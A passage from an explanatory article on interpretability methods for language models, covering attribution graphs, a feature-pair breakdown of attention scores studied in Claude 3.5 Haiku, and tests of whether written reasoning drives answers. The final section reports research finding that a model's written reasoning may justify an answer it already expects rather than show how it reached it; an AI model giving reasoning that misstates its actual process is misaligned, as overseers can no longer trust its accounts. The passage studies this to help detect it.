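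Other methods build links between sentences from scores for tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores of all token pairs between two sentences. If only one word in each of two 20-word sentences matters, the score for that pair is divided by 400. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, adds up direct and indirect paths. In the earlier example, suppose the strength of the link from the document to "born in 1990" is 0.8, and from that statement to "34 years old" is 0.5. The indirect path then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, before any discount for its length. Adding up paths recovers the source that ContextCite can miss, but it doesn't show whether the model needed two sources together.

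### Splitting attention into pairs of features

The methods described so far measure whether one part of a text affects another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model combines two parts inside an attention head. The researchers work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An attention head calculates a score for how strongly one position, the query, should attend to another, the key. Kamath and colleagues describe the model's internal state at each position as a sum of features, patterns that people can often interpret, such as "yellow" or "banana". The score then splits into products:

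$$\text{score} = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\bigl(u_i^{\top} W v_j\bigr) + \text{remaining terms}.$$

Here a_i is the strength of feature i at the query, and b_j is the strength of feature j at the key. The vectors u_i and v_j represent the two features, and the matrix W determines how well they match for this head. If "yellow" has a strength of 2, "banana" has a strength of 3, and their match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing. This makes it an interaction in the sense used earlier, but its output is an attention score, not the model's answer.

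When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, the method found two groups of heads, one that detects matching properties and one that detects conflicts. "Yellow" and "banana" together raised the first group's attention scores and lowered the second's, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. Kamath and colleagues then weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the input to these heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This change is strong evidence that the model used the comparison. Raw attention weights alone can't provide such evidence.

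A second example resembles the difference between models A and B. The model had to complete a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" after a second mention of "Aunt Mary". Part of the attention score came from pairing a "Mary" feature at the query with a "token after Mary" feature at the key. Another part came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles, present at both positions. Pairing this feature with either of the other two contributed little. A single attention weight would have combined these contributions into one number.

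The method explains how the model combined information at one step, but not the whole path to the answer. Positions compete for attention, so a high score matters only if other positions score lower, and the method doesn't automatically identify which other positions matter. The features also miss part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues showed that the model attended to a "correct answer" feature, but because of this gap they could not fully trace how it had identified the correct answer.

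The examples are short prompts, so they don't show how well the method works across thousands of tokens. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a separately trained system for extracting features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also looks for the features that cause an attention head to attend to a token, so this approach isn't limited to one company's models.

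### When the written reasoning isn't what the model used

A model can write "Velmar is in Norway, so the director was born in Norway" without using that relation to reach its answer, so these methods are still needed when the reasoning is written out. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether prompts contained the final answer and found that models relied on it more than on the accompanying reasoning. The paper concludes that written reasoning may often justify an answer the model already knows or expects. The evidence for this is strongest when the prompt supplies the answer and weaker for reasoning that a model writes without one.

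We can test whether a model relied on a written step by changing that step. If we replace "Norway" with "Sweden" in the reasoning about Velmar and the answer changes to "Sweden", the model relied on that step. If the answer stays "Norway", the result is harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single important step often had little effect, and attributed this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

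The document could provide the same kind of backup, so the test should also change "Norway" in the document, first alone and then together with the written step. If the answer changes only when both change, the two sentences are redundant. If it never changes, the model must be getting "Norway" from somewhere else, whatever it writes in its reasoning.
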